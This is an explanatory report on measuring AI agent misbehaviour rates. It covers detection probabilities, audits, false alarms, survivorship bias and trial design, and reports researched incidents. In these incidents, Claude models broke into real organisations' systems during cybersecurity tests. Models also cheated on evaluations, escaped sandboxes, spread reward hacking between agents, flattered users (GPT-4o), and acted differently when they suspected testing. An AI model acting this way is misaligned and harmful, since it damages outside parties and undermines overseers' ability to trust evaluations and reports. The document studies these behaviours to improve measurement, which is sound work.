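Estimating how often a deployed model commits violations requires a definition of a violation, a count of the conversations in which one could have occurred, and the chance that someone notices and records a violation. Published figures often lack at least one of these.

The estimate of 120 is rough. Even if the detection probability is exactly 10%, 12 records are compatible with an underlying level of about 60 to 210 violations. The best estimate would be 240 if the detection probability were 5%, and 60 if it were 20%.

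Better detection can also make an improving agent look worse. If the true number of violations falls from 120 to 60 while the share the company notices rises from 10% to 30%, the number it records rises from 12 to 18.

### Conduct and belief

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines cheating in a way that a reviewer can apply to a log. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model cheats when it goes outside a task's scope or breaks the task's rules to reach a goal by a route the task should not permit, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. Leaving out intent makes the definition more practical, because models often said that actions meeting it were allowed, and called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. By this definition, every model that AISI examined attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity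 tests.

Definitions that depend on what a model believed are harder to apply. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's live database.

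In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were part of the simulation. By September, it concluded that the incidents showed two forms of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

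Two experiments support the change. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the system outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also added stronger signs that the internet was real and replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by that route.

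The other incidents fit the new definition less clearly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was targeting was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. None of the instructions listed which systems were in scope. This case might not count if misbehaviour means breaking an explicit instruction, but it would count if misbehaviour includes any access the owner had not authorised.

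It is better to record the conduct first and the explanation separately when counting misbehaviour. After investigating a separate incident at AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) similarly advise evaluators, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Recording these cases lets readers exclude them if they object that the model was right about the simulation and that attacking a fake company harms nobody. Readers can't restore cases that the evaluator left out.

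### One incident or nine

The same events can produce wildly different rates, depending on the exposure.

| What the count covers | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 of about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

Anthropic's four incidents cover seven runs, because the four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same target count as one incident. Anthropic first searched transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. This search found three of the incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched far more widely, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated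 first stage passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review, and the search found no other case of similar or worse severity.

This result is reassuring evidence that Anthropic has not missed another serious incident. It is weak evidence of how readily the models misbehave, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave them no opportunity to attack a real company. The incident rate per transcript fell almost 3,000-fold between the two searches, although the models had not changed. A more informative denominator would be the number of runs in which a model could reach real systems and had no easy way to finish its task.

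The AISI figure has a much clearer denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for a similar exercise, and that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 36%. The rate comes from one exercise with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off, so it can't be multiplied by the number of Claude users to estimate misbehaviour in ordinary use. An incident database could reasonably list the nine runs as a single incident.

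A published rate may use an inconvenient unit even if it states the exposure. In a document covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a session. At 0.01% per completion, a session with 200 completions has about a 2% chance of containing at least one such action, if they are spread evenly. If they cluster in a few sessions, a smaller share of sessions is affected.

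A single disaster can make failure look almost certain if nobody counts how many deployments there were. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, analyse the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. They work backwards from the loss to estimate a 98% probability of failure per software deployment. But they chose the case because it failed, and they did not count the deployments that went well.

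### What each source misses

An organisation can learn about misbehaviour in several ways, and each has its own blind spots.

| Source | How a case enters the count | What it tends to miss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | A user notices a problem and complains | Conduct that users like or can't see | Known, if the company counts sessions |
| Incident databases | Someone publishes or submits an account | Minor, private and undiscovered cases | Usually unknown |
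| Automated review of logs | Software flags a session | Conduct it cannot recognise, and actions the log omits | Known |
| Random audits | A person reads a randomly chosen session | Very rare conduct, and faults the reader can't spot | Known |
| Staged tests | An evaluator creates a tempting situation | Situations nobody thought to stage | Known for the test, but not for real use |

User feedback is a poor guide to sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check. In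 a trial before the launch, users seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

User approval was part of both the training and the evidence that the training had worked. If a model learns to please users at the expense of honesty, its ratings can rise because it is misbehaving, and collecting more ratings won't reveal the problem.

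A larger study suggests that the problem isn't limited to one update. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated review to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might disempower users, for example by confirming false beliefs or making personal decisions for them. They found severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. Users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than other conversations. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the model's judgments or scripts, but stayed high when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A company that relied on complaints would therefore be least likely to hear about users who had adopted false beliefs.

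The study measured potential rather than confirmed harm, and transcripts can't show what most people did afterwards. But its estimate doesn't depend on users noticing a problem, so it is far better evidence about this kind of conduct than a satisfaction score.

Incident databases can show what goes wrong with AI systems, but not how often. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies largely on news reports and submissions, so the number of entries depends on how much people use AI and how much attention journalists pay to it, as well as on how the systems behave. If entries double while use triples, the number of entries per use has fallen by a third. One entry might also describe a single wrong answer, and another a fault that affected thousands of people. Evaluators can still use these databases to choose what to test.

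### Failures that nobody has noticed yet

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over about eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs roughly 40 scheduled jobs. A failure counted as silent if the automated checks reported no problem while it was happening. In one case, a logging fault fed error messages to a language model in place of news, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the 22 were ordinary software faults rather than misbehaviour by a model, but misbehaviour is hard to detect and count for the same reason.

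The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone noticed. In about 70% of cases, a person found the problem by reading what the assistant had sent. The system's 4,286 automated tests found almost none, mostly because Wu chose silent failures, and a failure that the tests had caught would not have counted as silent. The 70% is therefore weak evidence that people detect failures better than tests do.

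The data also include only failures that someone noticed. A failure that began on 1 May and took 60 days to discover would not have appeared in the study, which covered incidents up to early June. The true number is probably higher than 22, and the typical delay longer than the recorded ones suggest. Wu acknowledges the missing failures and the unknown length of the longest delays, and argues that incident reports should state how long a failure went unnoticed and who found it. Readers of an incident database could then at least see how much it depended on luck.

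A report of no problems may also mean that nobody could look. During the 60-day failure, the operating system blocked some diagnostic tools from reading the files they needed. The tools returned empty results, which the assistant recorded as normal. In another case, 67 automated checks had passed for months without running any code. Wu discovered this after deliberately introducing a violation that a new check should have caught.

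Planting known violations is also a good way to estimate the detection probability. If the broadband company hides 50 realistic rule violations in its agent's logs and its reviewers find 15, their detection probability for violations of that kind is about 30%. Real violations may be subtler than the planted ones, in which case 30% is too high.

If the company has two separate ways of finding violations, it can use the overlap between them to estimate how many both missed. Suppose customers report 20 violations, automated review finds 30, and six appear on both lists. The review found six of the 20 that customers reported, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all violations, then its 30 cases imply a total of about 100. The two lists contain 44 different violations, so about 56 are missing from both. But flagrant violations are easier for both customers and the review to find, which makes the overlap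 larger and the estimate too low.

### Clean audits and false alarms

A random audit has a great advantage over complaints, because the company knows exactly which sessions it examined. Suppose auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no violations. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

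upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of sessions audited = 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

Even with a limit of 0.1%, a company with ten million conversations a year could have 10,000 violations. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, auditors would have to read 30,000 conversations without finding a violation. Both limits assume that auditors recognise every violation they read. If they recognise 60%, the 0.1% limit rises to 0.1% ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17%. Auditors need to see the agent's actions as well as its replies.

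Software can review every conversation, but most of its alarms may be false when violations are rare. Suppose violations occur in one of every 10,000 sessions, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of sessions without one. About 92% of its alarms would be false.

| Per million sessions | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 100 | 90 |
| Without a violation | 999,900 | about 1,000 |
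| All | 1,000,000 | about 1,090 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 alarms are right, or about 8%. Anyone who reported the alarms as violations would put the rate at about 11 times its true level. If the evaluator knows how often the detector makes each kind of mistake, a formula can correct the rate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of violations that the detector catches. With the figures in the table, (0.109% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) gives 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

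The correction is unreliable in practice for rare conduct, because a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change the result. If the rate is really 0.09%, the same alarms imply about twice as many violations, and if it is 0.109%, they imply almost none. Few companies will know their detector that precisely. They would do better to have people check the alarms, which removes the need to know the false-positive rate. If reviewers confirm 90 of the 1,090 alarms and the detector catches 90% of violations, the total is 90 ÷ 0.9, or 100.

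UK AISI used an automated monitor to count cheating, and checked how many human-identified examples it missed. AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. That is reasonable if it missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but when the conduct is as rare as one case in 10,000, even a few false alarms would be enough to push the reported rate above the true one.

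### Three reasons deployed systems look safe

Survivorship bias can make even a perfect count of the systems in use too favourable, because companies withdraw the worst ones. Suppose ten companies each start using an agent for the same number of sessions. Eight of the agents break a rule in 2 of every 10,000 sessions, and the other two in 50 of every 10,000. If the companies soon withdraw the worse two, a survey at the end of the year would show a rate of 2 per 10,000, but the average for all ten agents as launched was 11.6. A company about to launch an untested agent should plan for the higher figure. Companies also withdraw model updates, so a study of the models ChatGPT was using in late May 2025 would have missed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

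Human reviewers also remove errors before anyone counts them. Srivastava and Sah express the expected loss from an automated decision as

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity of harm

The middle term depends heavily on supervision. If 50 of an agent's 10,000 proposed refunds are wrong and reviewers stop 45 of them, only five wrong refunds reach customers. A manager who sees five errors in 10,000 may decide that reviewers are no longer necessary. Without them, all 50 would get through, and harm would rise tenfold with no change in the agent. The company should record the refunds that reviewers reject as well as those that customers receive.

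The formula assumes that the agent fails equally often however closely people supervise it. Srivastava and Sah point out that this may not be true, because companies may test a system more thoroughly before letting it act alone. Staff may also write vaguer instructions when they know that someone will check the result. Even in these cases, low recorded harm under close supervision is still weak evidence about what would happen with less supervision.

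Companies also keep their riskiest tasks away from AI. Suppose the broadband company's agent breaks a rule once in 10,000 billing conversations and would do so once in 100 when closing accounts, a job the company reserves for staff. Its record looks excellent. If the company then lets it close accounts, and these make up 10% of its work, the overall rate becomes

(0.9 × 0.01%) + (0.1 × 1%) = 0.109%

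or about 11 times the old one. Keeping the agent away from account closures was sensible, but its clean record doesn't justify ending that restriction. The company should report the rate separately for each kind of task, and treat tasks the agent has never done as unknown.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The rule of three assumes that misbehaviour in one session does not make it more likely in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that this assumption can fail badly when agents work together. Vaid gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, but it could stay honest by submitting code that failed the test or by reporting the fault.

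When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. By the rule of three, its true cheating rate in that situation could still be as high as about 3.6%.

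Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop later agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, almost always one marked as rejected. A company that counted only approved cheats would have recorded one case and missed how common the attempts were.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent planted to cheat in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating reached 30% after three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. From that result, the rule of three would put the cheating rate below 0.1%, although many agents in the same kind of network had cheated on the first problem.

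An auditor of such systems should therefore count teams as well as sessions. Suppose an audit covers 3,000 sessions, 100 from each of 30 teams, and finds no cheating. If the sessions are independent, the upper limit on the cheating rate is about 0.1% of sessions. If cheating spreads so easily that a team cheats in all its sessions or in none, the audit contains only 30 independent observations, and the limit is about 10% of teams. Real teams will usually fall between these extremes.

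Vaid's experiments provide strong evidence that an accepted cheat can cause others, because Vaid changed what agents saw while keeping the task the same. The experiments don't show how often this happens in deployment, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

### Do staged tests predict conduct in use?

A staged test can measure how often a model misbehaves in a situation, but the rate in real use also depends on how often the situation arises. If a model takes a harmful action in 33% of tests that offer no honest way to finish the task, and one real session in 100,000 is like that, the rate in use is about one in 300,000. With the same test result, the rate is about one in 300 if one session in 100 is like that.

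Staged tests did not adequately warn of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic wrote that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never staged a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real and also had no permitted solution. Afterwards, it built tests that imitated the incidents. These included an exercise of that kind and a set of coding tasks that a model could complete only by leaving its sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

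| Model | Severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

The models rank differently in the two tests. Mythos 5.1 comes second in the cybersecurity exercise but last in the coding tasks, where Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rate. Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 ahead. In a third test, which imitated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, none of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack. A company therefore can't assume that a model's misbehaviour rate on one task will hold for others.

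Small changes to a test can matter as much as the choice of model. In one of Vaid's comparisons, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with four of 68 without that sentence. Anthropic also warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour. It says it does not know how often the conditions that lead to such behaviour arise in real use.

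The product people use may also differ from the one tested. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable, which is available to everyone, has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards could prevent some actions that a test of Mythos would count.

Predicting behaviour in deployment from tests is even harder when models suspect they are being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, when tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment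 evaluation in 96% of cases.

The two figures come from different tests. If the 96% applied to the sandbox test as well, the result would be an average of two rates:

3.1% = (0.96 × rate when the model considers that it is in a test) + (0.04 × rate when it does not)

The rate of misbehaviour when the model did not consider this could be anywhere from zero, if none of the misbehaviour occurred in those cases, to about 78% (3.1 ÷ 4), if all of it did. Both extremes are unlikely, but we can't narrow the range from the 3.1% alone. This rate probably matters most for ordinary work and has the least evidence behind it.

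A model that suspects it is being tested may not act differently as a result. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a measure from Anthropic's documentation that comes closer to showing whether it does. In 43% of audit transcripts, signals inside Mythos 5.2 linked its awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out, this doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed or whether it got better or worse.

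A model may behave more carefully if it suspects that someone is checking its behaviour, which would make it look safer than it is, or less carefully if it thinks the people and systems around it are fake. In Anthropic's imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they wrote that the environment was simulated. Evaluators could measure the effect by giving a model two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one that closely resembles real work, and comparing how often it misbehaves in each.

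The most direct way to check a staged rate is to compare it with random audits of real sessions. If the 3.1% rate held in ordinary use, auditors who read 1,000 sessions in which the model could have used outside credentials or files should find about 31 cases. If they found 100, the test would have far understated the rate, and if they found none, it would have overstated it. To choose the sessions, though, the auditors would need to know when the model had the opportunity, and a log of what an agent did often doesn't show what else it could have done.

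## Write the evaluation plan before the results come in

An evaluator who has already seen the results can often find one measure on which an AI system did well and another on which it did badly. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that handled some of Alibaba's customer-support chats, while workers supervised and took over when necessary. Chats became shorter, and the share of customers who came back with the same problem hardly changed. But customers gave much lower ratings to the kind of chat that the agent could handle. An evaluator who chose the main measure after seeing these results could have reported a success, no difference or a failure.

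The remedy is to choose the outcome to measure and the result that counts as passing before anyone knows which choices will make the system look better. Researchers can do this through preregistration, which means filing a dated plan with a public registry. A company can do a more limited version by sending its plan to its auditor before launch.

### A plan for the broadband company

Suppose the broadband company writes its plan before the agent goes live. Of its 10,000 monthly conversations, 6,000 are of a kind the agent can handle. The company will send half of those customers to the agent first and the other half straight to staff.

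| Part of the plan | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to send all 6,000 conversations a month to the agent first |
| Unit of randomisation | The customer, who keeps the same route for the whole trial |
| Comparison | Support staff working as they do now |
| Primary outcome | Problem solved: the customer does not contact the company about it again within 14 days, and human checks on a random sample confirm the fix |
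| Passing result | The 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of 3 percentage points or more |
| Limit on harm | Fewer than 1 harmful action in 2,000 agent conversations, whatever the other results |
| Missing cases | Customers count in their original group; anyone who cancels within 14 days counts as unsolved; unknown outcomes get a best and a worst case |
| Length | Two months, plus 14 days to catch late repeat contacts |
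| Model updates | The vendor keeps one version throughout; if it can't, the evaluator reports each version separately and restarts the count of clean audits |
| Immediate stop | The agent reveals one customer's data to another, or auditors find three harmful actions in the first 1,000 conversations |
| Publication | An evaluator outside the support department publishes the result either way |

The agent's group includes conversations that the agent passes to staff. If all 6,000 conversations went to the agent, it would solve 3,000 and pass on 1,500. If staff then solved 68% of those, the total would be 4,020, or 67%, compared with perhaps 70% if staff had handled everything. Counting the 1,500 as staff conversations would hide part of the agent's effect. In the Alibaba trial, workers who took over from the agent preserved service quality when the problem was technical, but were less successful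 when the customer was already frustrated.

Repeat contact is a poor measure on its own, because some customers give up. Suppose 84% of the agent's group and 80% of the staff group never come back, so the agent looks 4 points better. If checkers then find that the problem is gone for 80% of those customers in the agent's group and 87.5% in the staff group, the shares solved are 67% and 70%, and the agent is 3 points worse. The checkers should look at line tests and bills, and phone the customer if those don't settle it. They should not know whether the agent or staff handled the case.

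The limit on harm is separate from the primary outcome because the people who are harmed are not the people who benefit. If the two were combined in a single weighted score, a few thousand quick answers about routers could offset sending a customer's address to a violent former partner.

The plan also has to specify what the AI system will be compared with. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes a trial with 44,614 customers in which an online retailer compared a chatbot with an automatic notice that customer service was unavailable. The notice was the retailer's normal response to questions before a purchase, so it was a fair comparison for the retailer's decision. The same notice would be the wrong comparison for the broadband company, which would otherwise use its staff.

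When some outcomes are unknown, reporting a range is more honest than guessing. Suppose checkers confirm that 67% of the agent's group and 70% of the staff group had their problem solved, but can't establish the outcome for another 4% of the agent's group and 2% of the staff group. The agent's success rate is then between 5 points lower and 1 point higher than the staff's. The evaluator should then follow up on a random sample of the unknown cases. Customer ratings would leave far more outcomes unknown, since only 17% of the Alibaba chats received one.

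### How many conversations the trial needs

The number of conversations depends on the smallest difference that matters. Here, a fall from 70% to 67% would leave another 180 customers a month with their problem. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the trial's power) with a test at the 5% level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.70, p₂ is 0.67, and the 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. The answer is about 3,760 conversations per group. With 3,000 a month in each, the company would have them in five and a half weeks. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many.

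A trial can fail to detect a fall without ruling one out. If the agent's group does 2 points worse in a trial of this size, the confidence interval runs from about 4.1 points worse to 0.1 better. This difference isn't statistically significant, so a vendor could announce that the agent had matched the staff, even though the result is compatible with a 4-point fall. The plan therefore requires the interval to exclude a 3-point fall. If the two routes really are equally good, a trial with about 3,700 conversations per group has an 80% chance of passing that test.

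These figures assume the company knows whether every problem was solved. If it checks only 400 silent customers per group, the margin of error on the difference is more than 4 points, even with two months of data on repeat contacts. To get back to 80% power over those two months, it would have to check about 2,300 per group. Many plans probably underestimate the cost of these human checks, since counting repeat contacts is free.

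Randomising customers has a weakness here, because both groups share the same staff. If the agent shortens the queue, customers waiting for a person benefit too, and the trial understates what the agent is worth. Wang and colleagues found that workers with the agent paid more attention to the chats they still handled themselves. Randomising whole teams, each with its own queue, would capture such effects, but it requires more conversations. The multiplier is called the design effect:

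design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of conversations per team and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike results are within a team than between teams. With 200 conversations per team and a ρ of just 0.01, the design effect is about 3, so each group needs about 11,200 conversations from 56 teams.

Running the trial for longer may not help. However many conversations each team handles, a group's conversations can't be worth more independent ones than its number of teams divided by ρ. With 20 teams and a ρ of 0.01, the limit is 2,000, well short of 3,760. The Alibaba trial randomised 647 workers, who handled 680,676 chats. If ρ were also 0.01 there, those chats would be worth about 59,000 independent ones, which is still plenty.

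### How many clean audits the limit on harm needs

By the rule of three, auditors have to read 6,000 agent conversations without finding a harmful action before the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. The agent's group produces 3,000 a month, so the auditors must read all of them for two months. If auditors recognise only 60% of harmful actions, they need 10,000 conversations, which takes more than three months. The company could therefore know whether the agent solves enough problems weeks before it knows whether the agent is safe enough.

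Good agents can also often fail a test that allows no harmful actions. An agent whose true rate is 1 in 10,000, one-fifth of the limit, has a 45% chance of at least one harmful action in 6,000 conversations. The company could instead plan to read about 9,500 conversations and allow one harmful action. The same agent would then pass about 75% of the time.

Auditors have to choose between these rules in advance. If they plan to read 6,000, find one harmful action and only then decide to read 3,500 more, they give the agent a second chance to pass. An agent exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time under that improvised rule, compared with 5% under either fixed rule.

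Model updates make the audit harder because conversations with the old model are weak evidence about the new one, so the count has to restart. If the vendor updates the model every six weeks, the trial will never reach 6,000 conversations for any version. The company would have to accept a looser limit, ask the vendor to delay updates, or keep staff approval for the riskiest actions.

Checking the results repeatedly creates a similar problem for the primary outcome. If the company tests for a difference after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant one, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. It should compare resolution rates only at the end, or set a much stricter threshold for an earlier look. It can still check for harm every day. The rule of stopping after three harmful actions in 1,000 conversations is strict enough, because an agent exactly at the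 limit would trigger it only 1.4% of the time.

### Outcomes that change after the results

Medicine has the best measurements of how closely researchers follow their plans once the results arrive. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against their protocols or registry entries. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that they were new.

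Fifty-eight of the trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy. That figure may overstate the problem, because the average trial had 12 secondary outcomes and omitting one was enough to count. More seriously, 13 trials left out a primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge motives, but they cite an earlier review in which switched outcomes favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials that researchers could assess.

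A public plan does little good unless someone compares it with the results. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report planned outcomes and declare any changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received.

Researchers can still change a plan for good reasons. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes at the end of their own study and labelled them as additions, which lets readers give them less weight. The broadband company might discover in week three that its records miss complaints made on social media. It should start counting them, note the date, and report the result with and without them.

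An evaluator can also make a disappointing trial look successful by picking out a subgroup with good results. If an agent makes no difference to any of 20 kinds of customer, and the evaluator tests each kind separately at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit. A support director could then announce that the agent works for rural customers over 60. The claim may be true, but the company should test it on new customers from that group before building a service around it.

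Some results are never published. Suppose 40 companies each test an agent that has no effect. On average, one will find a significant benefit by chance and one a significant harm. If only the company that found a benefit publishes, the public evidence is one successful trial. Laws in many countries require medical researchers to register trials, so outsiders can at least look for unpublished ones. A company testing a support agent generally has no such duty, and even large, well-designed experiments on deployed AI don't show how many others went unpublished.

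The plan should also name the decision that depends on the trial. Alibaba gave the agent to all its support workers the day after the experiment ended. Customers from the final week could still come back with the same problem, so the complete results came too late to influence the launch, although they could have led the company to reverse it.

### Who measures and who may publish

The concern about a conflict of interest in the MIT NANDA report applies even more to a vendor that evaluates its own product. At the broadband company, the support director shouldn't run the evaluation either, especially if a bonus depends on the result. But an outside evaluator may still depend on the company for access to the records and permission to publish.

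In late 2026, AI laboratories began testing terms for outside assessors who examine their models and safety practices. The assessors' contracts address the same problem. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

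| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors | OpenAI agrees a separate, narrower scope with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require cuts, and decides what counts as sensitive | OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential information |
| Delay or veto | Anthropic has no veto over findings | OpenAI can request a delay |

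EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the terms of METR's access, under which Anthropic can require redactions only within predefined categories. Three weeks after the announcement, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It also said Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than a set of predefined categories.

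The amount of redaction is a poor guide to an assessor's independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, yet Anthropic redacted nothing. They had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. METR saw far more in October but could show readers only some of it.

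OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive in several ways. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and states that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will disclose which requests for further access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people inside OpenAI for four months and the right to explain publicly what limited their work.

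Conversations with employees are particularly difficult. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before substantive conversations with employees who aren't on a pre-approved list, and that a critic of the programme complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule keeps out rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold anything that only its employees know.

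Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators did a good job. METR's October assessment fell well short of that because of the redactions. A laboratory can reasonably object that publishing its training methods would help competitors, and perhaps people with worse intentions. The broadband company has a much weaker case for secrecy, because it could protect customers' details and still publish the number of problems its agent solved.

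The company's contract with the evaluator could allow cuts to personal data and security details but never to the counts behind a result. It could also cap any delay at 30 days and let the evaluator list every cut. The evaluator should draw the random samples from the raw logs, because a company that chooses which conversations to hand over can bias the result even if it redacts nothing. Support staff should be able to talk to the evaluator without their director's approval, since they will know about problems that are missing from the agent's log.

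### Slow, costly and soon out of date

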